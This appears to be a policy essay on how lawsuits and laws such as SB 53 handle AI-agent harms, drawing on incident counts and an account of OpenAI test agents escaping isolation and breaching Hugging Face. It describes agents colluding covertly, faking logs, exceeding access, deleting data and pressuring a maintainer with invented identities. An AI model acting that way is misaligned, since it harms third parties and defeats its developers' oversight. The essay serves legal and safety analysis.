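On one reading of this history, the chatbot cases are building law that will later cover agents. Sharkey's account of product liability supports this reading, since courts repeatedly extended old rules to new machines. Families suing over chatbots may have to establish that software is a product and that free speech doesn't protect every output. If appeals courts agree, the injured worker in the example could rely on those rulings instead of arguing both points again.

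The October 2026 state suits offer some direct evidence for this reading. They are mainly about conversations, children and false safety claims, but they also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. A dispute about chatbots has brought agents before courts that might otherwise not have considered them. However, the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the inclusion of agents is closer to one decision than eight.

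The early cases may instead keep attention on conversations and minors. The statutes support this reading more than the case law does. SB 243 covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship, and the GUARD Act concentrates on children. K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to cite SB 243 as evidence of which risks were foreseeable and which safeguards were reasonable, even in cases it doesn't directly cover. That could help another family, but it would do little for the supplier. An agent's developer could point out that California chose to exclude business tools from the law.

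Legislators kept working on other risks despite the attention to chatbots. California enacted AB 316 and SB 53 in the same autumn as SB 243, and both matter more for agents than SB 243 does. Without the chatbot deaths, legislators might also have spent the time on something unrelated to AI. Showing that the cases displaced work on agents would require an example of a proposal about agents that failed because lawmakers were busy with chatbots, and the hearing records and bills discussed here contain none.

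Each reading fits a different part of the law. Product liability and negligence law can also apply to agents that injure people or damage property, but most of the companion chatbot rules can't.

The nonprofits want to block the further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They don't have to prove that a defective product injured anyone, because they are instead suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They are asking for a court order rather than damages. But a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, so the nonprofits may have to show what they lost because of the agents' behaviour before a court considers whether the companies can control their agents.

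## Looking for autonomous-agent harms in the record

Lawsuits over AI agents were still rare in the autumn of 2026. Agents may have done little harm by then, or the harm may not have reached the courts. To tell which, researchers need a list of agent incidents that doesn't depend on lawyers or journalists. Users' posts on social media provide one, and AI companies' searches of their own logs provide another.

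### Complaints on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for posts on X in which people share a screenshot of an AI system misbehaving, or a link to the conversation. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. It also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so many of its incidents involve no deception.

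A keyword search covering 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Excluded |
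| 3 to 4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it is partial or doubtful, or the behaviour is minor | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
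| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising it to 6 would leave 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would leave 30. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. But the researchers had picked some of those posts as examples of particular behaviours, so agreement may be lower on borderline posts. This matters because 74 percent of the incidents score exactly at the cut-off.

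In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the code, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't seem to explain most of the increase in incidents.

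Growth in the use of agents might explain the rise, though. Developers released several new models and tools for agents during those five months. Suppose people used agents three times as much and became 1.6 times as likely to post evidence when something went wrong. The count would then have risen 4.8-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

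The project became the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. It counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The July figure is close to the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, and June's total was probably between 150 and 200. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the count fell in the spring before rising again.

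### Who is missing from the posts

People who post about AI on X tend to work in technology, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few systems in hospitals, schools and government offices. Many developers can't share what happened at work because of confidentiality rules. The sample may also contain fakes, since screenshots are easy to alter.

Successful deception is especially likely to be missing from the record, because a user can post evidence that an agent lied only after discovering the lie. In one case, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a more capable model and then confessed. If it hadn't confessed, the user might have had nothing to post. A fall in the count could therefore mean that agents had become more honest or that users had become worse at catching their lies.

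Most of the harm in the study was minor or easy to reverse, but there were exceptions. One coding agent deleted a company's production systems, including two and a half years of student submissions. Another erased a user's entire drive, which held years of photographs and client work. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny amount. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that incompetence could explain these cases as well as scheming could.

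The person harmed in such cases is often the customer who was using the agent. That customer has usually accepted the developer's terms and may have lost only things with little market value, such as family photographs. Many of these incidents would therefore never become lawsuits, even if every user knew what the agent had done.

### One entry for 300 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. Between May and July 2026, the database added only 11 incidents to its group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, whereas the Observatory counted more than 300 in July alone. Part of the gap comes from the database's reliance on news, and part probably comes from delay. The first incident listed for those months concerns an agent inside Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to the wrong employees (AI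 Incident Database, 2026). It happened on 18 March, so at least six weeks passed before the database added it.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because the database includes only incidents that caused harm or nearly did, while the Observatory counts bad behaviour whether or not it hurt anyone. But the gap could remain large even on the database's standard. To use an invented proportion, if only one in ten of the July incidents met that standard, there would be about 30 in one month, compared with the database's 11 in three months.

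The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for all of the Observatory's many July incidents, because the news story was about the total. It labels the systems involved as chatbot interaction and content generation. Someone counting entries would see one incident, and someone filtering by these labels would take it for a chatbot problem.

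This doesn't show that agent harms are harder to record than other AI harms. A similar search of X for wrong answers from chatbots might find far more incidents, nearly all of them also missing from the databases. A fair comparison would require searching for both kinds of harm in the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it hadn't released, in tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached its production database.

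Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). On 21 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly disclosed that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. California's later complaint gives a length of about two and a half days, perhaps because it uses a different start or end point.

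*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. Discovery therefore depended on the victim, and Hugging Face was an unusually capable one, an AI company that uses AI in its own defences. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that many other organisations have weaker security and asks who else the agents might have reached.

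OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR said it would answer a specific set of questions, not look for every root cause. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand what had happened.

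Some accounts, including Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. On either account, the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them by means it hadn't allowed. That makes the event hard to classify in a database that separates AI systems with goals of their own from systems that don't work well. It is also hard to count, because the attack could be recorded as one incident, 700 agents or 17,600 actions.

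### What companies found in their own logs

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April. In one of the six, software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic attributed the incidents to internet access being left on through a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the evaluations.

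This is one of the few agent statistics with a denominator, and the rate is about one run in 23,500. It applies only to Anthropic's evaluations, and many of those runs may never have had a route to the internet, so it is weak evidence about the agents that customers use. Still, the review shows how much the record depends on whether somebody looks. The April case went unreported for about three months and came to light only after another company's agents caused a scandal.

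Other disclosures followed within weeks. According to Newport, Meta announced that one of its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's service to get into servers. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cyber tests. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Stokel-Walker says in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the findings expose a growing problem of control.

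In the most serious of those cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented human identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of harm, so nobody would have had a claim to bring to court. The public knows about this near miss because a government body chose to publish it.

Companies don't always disclose so quickly. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. From 26 May they made some of their edits under an account name that looked like the administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

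Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes and that the problem was far more complex than the public knew. Parekh (2026) quotes the story in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* and describes the episodes as models behaving in unexpected ways. That description could cover anything from cheating on a test to breaking into a company, so the figure can't be used as a count of harms.

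These searches also distort the timeline. A graph of agent incidents by publication date would show a burst from July onwards, but some of that increase would come from companies checking old logs and finding events from the spring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what AI systems can do. If so, better detection could raise the count further even as agents become safer.

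### California's lawsuit

State officials reacted within weeks of the attack. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states called for more transparency from OpenAI (City & State Pennsylvania, *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The coalition argued that the breach showed a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

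On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint makes two main claims:

- **Unfair competition.** The state says that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the nonprofits suing under the same law, the attorney general doesn't have to show a loss of money or property.
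- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as its health or safety. It suits a danger spread over many people, none of whom has lost enough to sue.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out one over opioid marketing. Lead paint stays in a house until someone removes it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over, so the state may have to persuade the judge that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger.

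According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc lists several of the cases. Agents got into RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers, took data from Australian government websites, and gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. There were also incidents at the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

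The state also alleges that OpenAI, when questioned, refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The state further alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped.

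OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support that reply, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

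Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a court order to change OpenAI's business practices. The state also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained unlawfully and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but California judges can count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties that a judge had calculated from misleading communications about surgical mesh.

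If the judge counts this way, misleading the public could cost OpenAI far more than letting its agents escape. The state would then have a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI said about safety. A ruling on those statements could make AI companies more careful about their promises without settling how carefully they must contain an agent.

### Other agent cases in court

Amazon brought a suit involving an AI agent before California did. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and that Perplexity disguised the agent's activity. Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to shop for them, so the dispute is about whose permission an agent needs rather than loss of control.

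The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited the Hugging Face attack in court before California did. The table compares these suits with the one brought by the nonprofits that want to halt frontier AI development.

| Lawsuit | Filed | Plaintiff | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | November 2025 | A large company | Shopped on Amazon without its permission |
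| Eight state suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | State governments | Secondary, except in Iowa's claim about testing |
| California's suit against OpenAI | November 2026 | A state government | Central |
| Nonprofits' suit against five AI companies | November 2026 | Campaigning organisations | Evidence that companies can't control their agents |

None of these plaintiffs is an individual who lost files or money because of an agent. Such cases may exist in small claims courts or private arbitration, where they would be hard to find. If the definition of an autonomous agent included self-driving cars, courts would have been hearing agent cases since at least 2018.

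### Known, reported and litigated incidents

The next table lists the main counts. They measure different things and overlap in unknown ways, so dividing one by another would not give a pass-through rate.

| Where the count comes from | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, quoted by Parekh | Episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September 2026 | Tens of thousands |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Incidents that users posted on X in 2026, as of August | More than 1,600 |
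| California's complaint | Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing | More than 80 |
| AI Incident Database | New entries about agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, May to July 2026 | 11 |
| Lawsuits | State suits mainly about agents escaping control | 1 found |

California's suit is good evidence that the legal system does not ignore agents. The state sued exactly four months after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and Iowa had made its claim a month earlier, while Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death. Tort law often offers no remedy for an agent break-in, and SB 53's loss-of-control category didn't apply because nobody was hurt. California avoided both obstacles by using broad laws that a state can enforce without having suffered a loss itself.

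But the attack was easier to discover and more likely to draw attention than other agent incidents. The victim was a well-known company that could detect the intruder, identify it as an AI agent and reconstruct what it did. The developer admitted responsibility within days. The attack was also dramatic enough to draw the attention of journalists, members of Congress and 15 states. If the agents had broken into a small firm with no security staff, the firm might never have noticed, and OpenAI might not have found out either.

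News coverage of the complaint identifies about six of the 80-plus incidents, so more than 90 percent have no public description. How much that omission matters depends on whether the rest include more break-ins or were all brief escapes that touched nobody else's systems. The warnings to dozens of other organisations suggest that at least some were serious. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI and the attorney general are fighting over the missing details.

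State officials still focus mainly on chatbots rather than autonomous agents. The Florida Attorney General and the eight states that sued in October are concerned mostly with harm to ChatGPT's users. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Suits like these have identifiable victims and bereaved families, while the people whose birth dates an agent may have read probably don't know about it.

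The evidence is consistent with a record that captures a spectacular agent attack quickly but misses most smaller ones. It is weaker on whether agent harms are missed more often than harms from other AI systems, since small chatbot harms rarely reach court either. If California's suit reaches discovery, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over its files on the other incidents, which could fill part of the gap. If the suit settles before then, those incidents could remain undescribed.

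## Whether laws written before a disaster close the gap

SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, so the state shouldn't have needed a lawsuit to learn what OpenAI's agents had done. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed similar rules. Legislators wrote these laws before any AI system had caused a mass disaster, which makes them the strongest evidence against the idea that AI rules only follow recorded injuries. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these laws.

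### How SB 1047 became SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. According to Mission Local, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that the bill would have made large companies liable for catastrophic harm.

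Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (California Governor's Office, 2024). The group reported in June 2025. According to Transformer, its recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, but the group said little about liability.

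Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower from the start and narrowed further. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft that still included outside audits. By September the committee was describing a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

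The late change that matters most for autonomous agents is an added condition of physical harm, which Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. At an earlier hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener gave "a loss of model control" as an example of an incident that developers would have to report, and didn't mention injuries. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

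### Testing the definition on the July attack

One of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's agents took any weights in July. Even if they had copied an entire model to a server abroad, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this heading unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

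Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The statute defines catastrophic risk by both conduct and scale. The attack closely matches the conduct, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it falls short of the required scale, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The more natural reading is that harm on that scale has to occur, though a lawyer could argue that only the risk has to be that large and any resulting harm counts, since the text in AGORA sets no separate minimum for the harm.

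Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and one injured person is enough. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, misdescribed this test at a hearing on 10 August 2026. She said it would have to be reasonably foreseeable that loss of control would lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk. Even under the correct test, the July attack doesn't count, since there are no reports of anyone being physically injured.

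The remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, needs no injury at all, but it has several conditions.

| Condition in SB 53 | The July attack |
|---|---|
| A frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Probably met |
| The model deceives its developer | Agents exchanged secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local |
| The deception serves to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably met, though METR thought the agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI scored the test |
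| It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | Arguably met, because the tests measured hacking |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

The last condition is the hardest, and the statute gives no way to measure it. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a software company shows little about the risk of 50 deaths. But hundreds of agents cooperated without permission and hid what they were doing, which suggests the same controls might have failed if the agents had been pursuing something more dangerous.

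Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan then listed the conditions as she understood them: computing power, spending, the injury or death of 50 people, or a billion dollars. Neither mentioned deception, the one part of the definition that might apply. METR's report, with its evidence about the agents' behaviour, came out later that month. Snow's conclusion may be correct, but the exchange doesn't show that the state had considered deception.

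The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is a fair description. But Snow acknowledged at the hearing that in this case the state was relying on companies to volunteer information about agents breaking into other companies' systems.

Anthropic's incidents exposed another gap in SB 53, which encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model.

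### What the law does without an incident

The case for SB 53 is stronger when it includes the law's duties beyond incident reporting, which apply whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

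These duties can apply to agents in cases that the incident rules don't cover. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 with its latest model releases. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company had committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control, and the group said it had not done so. The allegation is about missing disclosures, so proving it doesn't require showing that the models hurt anyone.

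Outsiders can see only some of the information these duties produce. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, but one of the models in the July attack was an internal prototype. The summaries on internal use are confidential. Members of the public can file incident reports through a portal run by Cal OES, the emergency services office, so a company like Hugging Face could report an attack. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

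*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It also says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The first official summary of incidents is due in 2027. If the state's reading is right, that summary might list zero loss-of-control incidents for a year in which OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80. A legislator who took that figure at face value would conclude that agents were under control.

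### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. The text of the vetoed bill supports this, though not conclusively. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The attack fits both descriptions, but the state would still have had to decide whether it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

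Both texts therefore include a test based on increased risk. SB 1047 applied it to any unrequested autonomous behaviour or failure of controls, while SB 53 applies it only to deception and otherwise requires that harm has already happened.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, makes the larger claim that SB 1047's audits could have helped prevent such incidents. This is harder to support, because auditors might have examined only the models customers use and missed that OpenAI's test environments leaked. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate after the attack, but the two groups agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had been effective. A legal right to audit could have prevented the company from setting that limit.

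### Proposals after the attack

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

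This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because it uses the word "could", some near misses. But it fits that attack so closely that it might miss other harms. Agents that took over a German wiki to use as a message board may not have compromised anything confidential. In a British government test, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which was already public. An agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them might also fall outside the definition. Rachlinski criticized Congress for tailoring its hazardous waste law too closely to Love Canal, and the same criticism applies here.

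OpenAI's emphasis on training and evaluation also leaves out part of the problem. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about them. The main obstacle in July was the injury requirement.

In September, Wiener instead joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind New York's and Illinois's laws, in calling on AI companies to agree to slow down until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*). Their request would not change what companies have to report.

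By early December 2026 California had not amended SB 53's definition. OpenAI had made its request ten days before the end of the legislative session. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety recommendations, and at a hearing on 27 October lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had meanwhile written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

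One related bill, on independent verification organisations, did become law after the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The attack can't have inspired the bill, because legislators were already considering it on 1 July, when it would have created a state commission on AI safety standards (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 813*, 2026).

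Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Each year, the Department of Technology reviews which models and developers the law applies to and recommends changes to the relevant definitions, but nobody has a duty to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and it defines a safety incident much as SB 1047 did. A model acting without a user's request could qualify if its behavior gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature that October, when MultiState (2025) noted that a New York governor can ask for amendments and might use them to bring the bill closer to California's law.

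That is largely what happened. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended law follows SB 53's definitions closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the July attack.

Illinois had also passed a law by August 2026, when Snow described it and New York's as very similar to SB 53. Similar laws in three states protect less against a drafting mistake than different laws would. If all three require an injury before a loss of control counts, an agent that breaks into companies but injures no one won't trigger the loss-of-control provision in any of those states.

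### The EU's wider definition

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025 the developers of these models have had to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome:

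- **Death or serious harm to someone's health.** There are no reports of either from the July attack.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** This is unlikely to apply, since Hugging Face recovered and is not a power grid or a hospital.
- **A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.** This could apply if agents obtained personal data about people in the EU.
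- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** This depends on whether the cost of a break-in counts as harm to property and how large it was.

An incident can therefore qualify without a physical injury, but something bad must still have happened. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. It calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face looks reportable under that wording.

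The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests.

The argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased prototype, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market during the tests. The exception also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one. A court could reasonably decide either way. If the companies' lawyers win, the EU's wide definition of a serious incident wouldn't apply at the stage when some of the most capable agents first escape.

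The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could settle how far the research exception goes, but it would come after the companies had themselves disclosed the incidents.

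The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can an incident count without an injury? | Does it cover the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if it involves certain kinds of deception or catastrophic property damage | No, according to the state |
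| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Not adopted | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Too late to apply |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, unless the research exception applies |

### Where the injury requirement came from

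A law about future risks can still have a reporting rule built around the kinds of injury courts already recognise. SB 53 is the clearest example, because whether a loss of control counts under its reporting rule depends on whether anyone was hurt, much as it would in negligence law.

This doesn't show that earlier lawsuits caused the problem. Legislators in California and New York had already written definitions that didn't require an injury, so they could imagine an incident without a victim. The injury requirement was added during negotiations over narrower laws, and industry lobbying explains that at least as well as the selection effect does. The selection effect may have contributed indirectly, because opponents could call the risk hypothetical as long as nobody could point to an example. But even a complete record of incidents might not have changed their minds in 2024, when agents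 were much less capable.

There is also a good reason for a narrow definition. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. If developers had to report 20,000 such episodes a year, the state would receive about 55 a day, most of them probably trivial, and officials could easily miss the important ones.

A rule could avoid this by requiring a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system. At the August hearing, Guru said that Anthropic's review of about 141,000 test logs had found three such cases, involving three organisations. OpenAI's total would be higher, but judging by the known figures, the industry would probably file dozens or hundreds of reports a year rather than tens of thousands. The rule would still miss an agent that escaped its controls but stayed within its developer's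 network. SB 1047's test of increased risk could cover some of those cases, but it would lead to more arguments about what counts.

### Do future risks crowd out present victims?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that legislators spend too much time on imagined disasters and too little on people AI has already harmed. Zoe Lofgren, one of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. On this view, lawmakers should give more weight to the record of lawsuits and incidents.

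Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks.

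Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. They were already much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. If legislators respond to public opinion, these views would give present victims an advantage.

The experiments are good evidence about public concern but weaker evidence about legislation. A survey participant can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a committee that spends a day on one bill can't spend that day on another. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage.

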